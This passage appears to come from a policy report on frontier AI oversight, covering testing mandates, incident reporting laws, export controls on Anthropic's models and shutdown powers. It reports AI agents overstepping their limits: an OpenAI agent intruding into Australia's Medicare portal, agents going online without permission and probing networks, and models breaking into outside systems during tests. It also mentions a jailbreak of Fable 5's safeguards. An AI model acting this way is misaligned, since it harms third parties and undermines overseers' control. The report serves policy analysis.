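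The agencies had until 1 August to set up the benchmarks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Three days after that deadline, five Democratic senators pressed the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk. Senator Mark Warner's office said in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) that basic questions remained about the order's implementation. The order does not require the agencies to publish the threshold or to name the models that reach it.

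A developer that skips the tests breaks no law, and the order specifies that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it creates substantial machinery, which a later law could make compulsory. A company that sells to the government already has a good reason to cooperate, while a foreign company that publishes its weights has hardly any.

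Because the results are classified, no outside researcher can discover the mistake if the NSA sets the threshold too high. Even developers may not see everything, because the order tells agencies to share their assessments only "as appropriate". There are sensible reasons to keep hacking tests secret, since published tasks could help attackers and developers could train their models to do well on them. Independent scientists with security clearances could help by reviewing the tests in private.

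The access period also depends on a planned release. OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the 30 days might never have begun. A company can use such a model internally for months and give it access to the company's code and networks, while the government never gets its main opportunity to examine the model.

### Voluntary access in Britain, legal duties in Europe

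Britain's AISI also relies on developers' consent. Several developers let it test models before release, but it has no legal power to demand a model or delay a launch. It publishes some of its findings, which outsiders can check. Its own incident in July showed that government tests can cause harm too.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, try to provoke failures and reduce the risks they find. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines, and to demand access to a model so that it can run its own evaluation.

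Developers still do most of the testing, and a model does not need EU approval before it goes on sale. Companies that follow the voluntary code of practice send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks at about the time it launches. The Commission can therefore question a developer's results, whereas AISI depends on the developer's continued cooperation.

### Bills that would compel testing or audits

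Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S.5061, which he unveiled on 21 July 2026, would make the NSA's access compulsory. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that a developer would have to give the NSA its model, along with the weights and the software that runs it, at least 21 days before release. The bill covers models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so. It would therefore cover biology, which the June order leaves out. A new board based at the standards agency NIST would develop the evaluations used to decide which models qualify.

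The developer would not need the NSA's approval, however, and the agency could only offer guidance on fixing what it found. A company could release its model on the 22nd day even if the NSA had found a serious flaw or had not finished its tests. The fine for refusing access would be at least $100,000 a day for as long as the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance. A year of fines would total at least $36.5 million, which a developer with billions in revenue might accept to launch on time. Handing over weights also creates another copy that spies could steal, so the NSA would have to guard it as closely as the developer does.

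The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, relies on private auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places greater demands on larger companies.

A "large" developer is one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it followed the plan. It would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

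A company could pass this annual audit by following a weak plan perfectly. The bill therefore adds a check on the plan itself for "very large" developers, which have revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. A government-licensed organisation would judge whether the plan was adequate and report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months. These assessments would also cover internal models, so they might have included OpenAI's prototype.

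The standard they would apply is hard to use. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, so two competent assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions.

Developers would also choose and pay their own auditors. The bill bars an annual auditor from having a financial interest in the company or accepting payment that depends on the results, but an auditor may still be lenient with a client it hopes to keep. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the auditors remained independent of the AI industry. Companies would have to publish a summary of each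 annual audit and a redacted copy of the report, so outsiders would see more than they do under the June order.

### The dispute over state law

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the bill would move the matters covered by frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The industry wants a single national standard. One of its trade groups, the CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), though most such bills have little to do with frontier models.

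On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one but override weaker laws. The bill would also widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

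Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that under a federal floor, somebody has to decide which law is "more protective". Suppose a state demanded a report within 24 hours, but only when somebody had been hurt. The federal bill would allow 72 hours and cover many incidents that hurt nobody. A company could reasonably argue that either law was more protective. The bill could avoid some of these disputes by requiring the laws to be compared one duty at a time, or by letting both apply.

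Representative Ted Lieu, the Democratic sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. He would reject any bill that stops states from going further than the federal standard, according to Broadband Breakfast. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can still veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support for frontier safety rules in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

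### Who must report what, and how fast

Reporting laws differ in who receives the report as well as in how quickly it must arrive.

| Measure and status | Who tells whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: in force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents; loss of control counts only if it injures or kills | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a public safety authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
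| New York's RAISE Act: signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers tell an office within the state's financial regulator | Critical safety incidents, defined largely as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act: duty in force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of systemic-risk models tell the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
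| EU code of practice: voluntary, published July 2025 | Companies that signed it tell the same bodies | Serious incidents, sorted by type | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cyber breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm |
| FRONTIER Act: introduced 23 July 2026 | Frontier developers tell the Commerce Department | Critical safety incidents, including any loss of control | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
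| AI Kill Switch Act: introduced 23 July 2026 | Covered companies tell the Department of Homeland Security | Covered incidents outside structured testing | 15 days |
| Australia: recommendation accepted 10 November 2026 | AI companies would tell the government | Misaligned behaviour, cyber incidents involving AI agents and possibly more | Not yet set |

*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors shortened its main deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days, in a draft they released in June, to 72 hours. The 72 hours would start when the developer had enough facts for "a reasonable belief" that an incident had happened, so the developer could not put off the report until its investigation was complete. Theft of a model's weights would also count as an incident, even if nobody got hurt.

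Warner's bill is less strict about incidents than about testing. PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda* describes the bill's incident reporting as voluntary and based on aviation safety systems. Britain is studying reports of near misses, in which an AI system came close to causing harm. Such reports would have included the malicious code that an agent in AISI's test failed to get approved.

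Australia is considering mandatory AI safety reporting, which would go further than its current commitments. On 10 November Prime Minister Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review he had ordered after the Medicare intrusion. He told reporters that they included mandatory reporting, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published text creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government has not released the review's findings, so outsiders cannot see what evidence led to the recommendations.

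Albanese also announced a regulator that would evaluate models independently and impose "significant penalties". The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises a Guardian report, lists the duties under consideration for AI companies. They include keeping safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use, publishing safety plans, allowing independent assessments and reporting incidents promptly. Ministers will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm (see the section on liability).

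### When would Australia have known about Medicare?

OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026. The company had recorded the intrusion by 12 August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. The table counts each deadline from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have discovered the intrusion, so the actual deadlines may have been earlier. It includes some rules that probably would not have applied, for comparison.

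| Rule | Would it have covered the intrusion? | Latest date for a report | Who would have received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not: nobody was hurt | 27 August | California |
| RAISE Act | No: not yet in effect | 15 August | New York |
| EU code of practice | Probably not: the effects were minor | 17 August, under the 5-day limit for cyber breaches | EU AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly, as a loss of control | 15 August | US Commerce Department |
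| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not: the agent pursued the goal it was given | 27 August | US Department of Homeland Security |
| An Australian law with a 72-hour limit | Probably | 15 August | Australian government |

The EU's binding rule requires reporting "without undue delay" rather than within a fixed number of days. A silence of 29 days would be hard to reconcile with that standard, but an intrusion into another country's statistics portal probably does not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident.

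None of these foreign rules would have guaranteed that Australia found out. An American agency might have chosen to pass a report to the Australian government, whose website the agent had entered, but the FRONTIER Act's reporting provisions give a foreign victim no right to see it. State attorneys general could ask to receive reports, while the Commerce Department would have to restrict access to staff who needed the information.

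An Australian law requiring companies to report within 72 hours would have brought the news forward by 26 days, and a 15-day deadline would have brought it forward by 14. Under either deadline, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles would have known before he met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 September. Neither would have shortened the 55 days between the intrusion and 12 August, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion. Better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian agency would have mattered more than the choice of deadline.

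A law also has to say where reports should go. OpenAI's email went to a public mailbox and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. National AI standards that Australia plans to finish by the end of 2026 would specify how companies must notify the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A staffed contact point would be cheap, and the government could set one up before the 2027 bill.

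### Do penalties discourage candour?

Companies may report less if a report exposes them to punishment. Much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents came from voluntary disclosures. Anthropic, for example, searched its test records without any legal order. If the law had imposed heavy fines for anything the search uncovered, the company's lawyers might have advised against searching.

Whether a fine encourages companies to report incidents depends largely on what the fine is for. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that failed to report in time could owe up to $1 million for each day of delay. The reporting duty carries no fine for the incident itself, so a company that discovers one is better off reporting it. Still, a report can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and demands for more information, and the company may worry that officials will use it as evidence of another offence.

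Another weakness of a duty that begins with discovery is that a company that never looks through its old records never has to report the incidents in them. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching past test runs, which a less careful company might not have done. Lawmakers could require developers to keep records of what their agents do and check them regularly. The FRONTIER Act's audits might partly meet this need, since an auditor could ask how the company looks for incidents.

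Governments can reward honest reporting, as the United States does in aviation. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, the space agency, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that a pilot reports promptly. Warner's bill draws on this approach. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI, however. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly under similar rules, but only a few companies train frontier models, so it would often be easy to guess which one had sent a report.

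Australia may combine the two approaches. HeadTopics reports that companies that come forward in time can expect some protection from penalties. This seems better than relying on goodwill alone, provided the protection covers only what the company reports and does not excuse earlier carelessness. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that, for now, they decide whether to notify anyone.

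### Watching for warning signs

Each test or incident report covers one model or one failure. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology proposed looking for patterns across them, using a method that intelligence agencies call indications and warning. Analysts begin with an event they fear, such as an invasion, and work out what would have to happen first. An army preparing to attack may cancel leave, move fuel towards the border and set up field hospitals. Analysts choose such signs in advance, watch for them and decide how many must appear before they warn the government.

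Signs of loss of control might include agents that get onto the internet without permission, collect passwords they do not need or interfere with monitoring. Any one of these could be a harmless fault, but several at one company, or the same sign at several companies within a few weeks, would be a reason to investigate. Analysts could watch for misuse in a similar way, for example by looking for a sudden rise in attempts to get round the safeguards on biology questions.

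Several warning signs came before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had caught agents using the internet without permission in May and probing its research network in June. Claude and Gemini models had also already broken into outside systems during tests. A government analyst who had seen all of this by early July might well have asked OpenAI to pause its hacking tests.

No analyst could have seen all the evidence. Anthropic did not discover its incidents until 24 July, and the early signs at OpenAI stayed inside the company. Few existing or proposed laws would have required anyone to report an agent that only left messages where it should not have. A warning system would therefore need reports of much smaller events than most incident laws cover, and companies would need to be able to report them with little risk of punishment.

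The important signs are also harder to pick out before an attack than after it, because they are mixed in with thousands of ordinary errors. An analyst who raised the alarm at every error would soon lose the government's attention. The list of signs would need regular revision because newer models behave differently. Even a correct warning can fail if the person who receives it does not act, as when OpenAI's staff looked into the June alarm and let the test continue.

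## Can export controls keep AI from hostile users?

Export controls can slow a hostile state's access to advanced chips, because somebody has to ship them across a border. They work much less well for AI models, since a person abroad can use a model that never leaves a server in the United States. In June 2026 the American government tried to control such remote use anyway. The developer could not tell foreign users from Americans, so it cut off access for everyone.

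### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations.

The system works best for physical goods. If a company wants to sell a machine tool to a Chinese factory, BIS can consider the tool, the buyer and the likely use, and customs officers can stop the shipment if there is no licence. Information is harder to stop, but the regulations also cover "technology", which they define as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". An American company might need a licence to show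 a controlled design to an Indian engineer in Texas, unless the engineer is a permanent resident.

A person who uses a hosted model never receives it, unlike a factory that gets a tool or an engineer who learns a design. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights stay in the United States and only access to the model's abilities crosses the border.

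The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control an item by publishing a rule or by telling one company in a private letter that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the government has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters take effect immediately, and a public rule often follows.

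### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic's Fable 5 is a public version of its Mythos 5 model, with extra safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using Mythos's hacking ability. Before the release, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic test the safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a way around the safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

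At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all users. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to decide. Even by Anthropic's account, these safeguards are hard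 to design, because an attacker and a defender may make exactly the same request.

The government may also have been concerned about Anthropic's choice of partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Export licences are much better suited to that problem than to jailbreaks, which an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one.

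On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute requires such approval, and neither does the June executive order.

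### Did the law allow it?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the government set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence for particular exports that pose an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

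The first difficulty is whether a model counts as "technology". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition of technology covers information needed for some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. Weights fit the definition better because they are information that a person can hold and use. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

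Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that a model's answers might be technology. If Fable gave a user information needed to build controlled hacking software, that answer could count as an export. This would solve part of the problem, since the user clearly receives the answer. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers. Most questions people ask a chatbot also have nothing to do with hacking. The theory could support a ban on the whole service only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides dispute whether they can.

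The government's case is weakest on remote use. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the foreigner receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill suggests that the House did not think BIS already had that power, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

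The government could answer that distillation makes remote use equivalent to a transfer, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of software that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes recover the source code from it, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect, since laboratories already use distillation on a large scale. Even so, distillation requires a huge number of answers, so it would justify limits on bulk use but is a poor reason to require a licence for a Canadian who asks one question.

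A rule about military intelligence in named countries does not easily extend to every foreigner. The best argument for extending it is that customers in friendly countries can resell access, as some already do. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gives the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for applying the rule to every country and use. Section 4817 does not have the same country limit, so it is the better basis for a worldwide control, though the government would still have to show that using a model is an export.

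One customer, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington over the directive on 23 June because its developers include Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argues that no statute authorises the directive. It relies partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used that doctrine in February 2026 to strike down tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers.

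The court does not appear to have ruled on Legion's claims. The controls ended a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that the government may impose such controls again. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave that argument some support in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he warned Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the testing process in the June order. That process is formally voluntary, but a company deciding whether to take part now has to consider what happened to Fable. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

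### Chips and computing power

Controls on hardware have a much firmer legal basis. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of advanced chips, which are physical goods that BIS can add to its list of controlled exports.

The government has not applied these controls consistently. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the American chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. These included 75,000 for Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign against Claude. None of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. A month after those approvals, the same department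 barred British and Canadian users from Anthropic's Fable model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, pointed out this contradiction at the time.

A Chinese company can also avoid the export rules by renting restricted chips in another country's data centre. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland describes it as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms away from groups of chips large enough to train advanced models. The rule again restricts remote use, but the government has a better argument than it had with Fable, because the chips left the United States. If an exporter needs permission to ship them, BIS can make that permission depend on who will use them.

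Three bills would go further. One, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China and other countries of concern, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200. Eastland reports that the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would make it permanent.

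The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips after export, so that a buyer in another country could not secretly pass them to China. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection became harder to sustain when Nvidia announced that some of its overseas cloud customers must install software that can locate its chips. Tracking can show where a chip is, but a customer in Shanghai may still be using a chip in Singapore remotely, so the government would also need the limits on remote use.

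The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML. American officials would first try to persuade allied governments to adopt matching restrictions, and would then impose American controls on foreign companies. An earlier version of the bill would have banned those companies from servicing some machines already in China, but the current one would allow it with American permission.

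| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Exports of model weights and chips | Issued January 2025; the government announced its repeal in May 2025 and does not enforce it |
| Directive to Anthropic | Foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | In force from 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled items | Passed the House in January 2026; still pending at the end of June |
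| Interim rule on overseas data centres | Chinese developers' rental of restricted chips abroad | Issued 16 November 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote use of them | Due to go into the defence bill; not law |
| Chip Security Act | Tracking of exported chips | Due to go into the defence bill; not law |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking machines and their servicing | Due to go into the defence bill; not law |

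Congressional leaders agreed to attach the three bills to the annual defence bill, and the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December 2026. Both chambers must still pass the final text and the president must sign it. The measures will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century and Trump has repeatedly opposed selling Blackwell chips to China. However, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from last year's bill.

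### Do controls buy time or speed up rivals?

The realistic case for chip controls is that they delay hostile users. A developer with fewer chips can train fewer large models and run fewer AI agents at once, and a spy who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them. A delay of several months would give defenders more time to fix software.

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in Townhall that the controls will help China's chipmakers. He voted for a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the law. Tiahrt sees the same thing happening with chips. The Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000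 a year earlier.

Huawei's sales show that China's chip industry is growing, but American controls may not be the cause, since China has good reasons to want its own chips whatever Washington allows. The number of chips sold is also a poor measure of how powerful they are. The satellite precedent is more persuasive as a warning about controls that cover only the finished product. A ban on selling chips to China gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market, which they can supply if they can still buy the best chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act is meant to deny them those machines.

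That plan depends heavily on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of the machines. The June directive probably made both countries less willing to cooperate. European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington, and Rasser argues that allies are already looking for ways to avoid that dependence. He also thinks that sudden shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good.

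Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude that American export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should concentrate on regulating it at home. The small gap between open-weight models and the frontier gives this conclusion some support, since Chinese laboratories publish many of the leading open models and American chip controls have not kept those laboratories far behind. But nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls.

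### Distillation and open-weight models

Export controls are poorly suited to preventing distillation. The laboratories that Anthropic accuses of it mostly used fake accounts, so a rule against serving Chinese customers would not have stopped them unless Anthropic could tell who they were. A licence requirement might give companies a stronger reason to check who their customers are. The remaining task is to detect distillation, for example by noticing thousands of accounts that ask similar questions, and companies can do this without an export rule. Chip controls could help a little at the next stage, because the distiller still needs computing power to train a model on the answers.

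Open-weight models are even harder to control. The export regulations exempt software that its maker has distributed widely, and the unenforced rule on model weights also exempted open models. The government can therefore try to restrict a model like Fable, which has safeguards and a company watching its use, but a model with neither escapes the rules as soon as its developer publishes it. A control could work only before publication and only on American developers, because American law gives BIS no practical way to stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing a model there.

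### Secret powers and a single company

Critics of the June directive also had a wider complaint, that security powers let officials act secretly against one company without making a rule for all of them. Representative Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, told Kessler that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters. The think tank CEPA objected that the government had used a mechanism designed for foreign adversaries against a company already suing it.

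That lawsuit came from a dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or, though the two are hard to reconcile, he might declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

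Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled almost entirely in Anthropic's favour in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. The statute at issue, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The court found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude after the Pentagon had installed it, and that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page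 memorandum that listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had increased. Two days after the date on the memorandum, its author emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. It applied section 4713 of a different law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract terms, not Anthropic's public statements. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive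 or subversive acts, as the words around it in the statute do.

Both courts could be right about what the statutes mean, because the wording differs. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. But the two rulings are hard to reconcile on why the government acted. The appeals court could point out that the Pentagon had tolerated years of public advocacy by Anthropic before the contract dispute. The memorandum is still awkward for the government, because it treats press coverage as part of the security risk.

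The appeals court's reading would also give officials broad discretion. National Law Review suggests it could cover any software company able to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The California ruling has removed one designation, but the other remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. The appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

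Because of this history, some observers saw the June directive as further punishment, and Hegseth encouraged that view by celebrating it. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within 18 days, which is evidence against that view. Anthropic had also described Mythos as too dangerous for a general release, so officials had reason to worry about a report that its safeguards had failed, whether or not they held a grudge.

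The government's main defence is that it has to act quickly and that it did its own analysis. Kessler told Congress that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the Commerce Department's testing centre assesses frontier models independently. He acknowledged that the other departments that review export licences had not reviewed the letter, but said the law did not require them to. Asked whether BIS should write more rules, he said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. In the Pentagon dispute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

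Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which the California court agreed it was free to do. But it does not justify making contractors stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth first announced. Secrecy can be necessary, because publishing a jailbreak's details would show attackers how to use it. But Anthropic says the June letter did not give it those details, even though the company had to fix the problem. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

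## Can a government order a rogue system to be shut down?

A government can order a company to switch off an AI system, but only if it has authority over that company. The European Union can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. The United States has no law written for this purpose, and in June 2026 it used export rules to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. The main American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would work well for a model running on its developer's own servers but hardly at all for copies held by others.

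### Powers that already exist

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a company restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". Although this is called a request, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that deliberately or negligently fails to comply, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

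The Commission would usually take other steps before making such a request. It can send a company formal questions, and if the answers are inadequate, *Article 92* in the European Commission's text lets the AI Office evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, after which it can make the company's promises legally binding. None of these steps has an emergency deadline.

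The Commission could request a model's withdrawal without evaluating the model first. Article 93 of the EU AI Act requires an evaluation before the Commission requests measures to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it requests a withdrawal. A judge would probably still want evidence that the withdrawal was necessary, and the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

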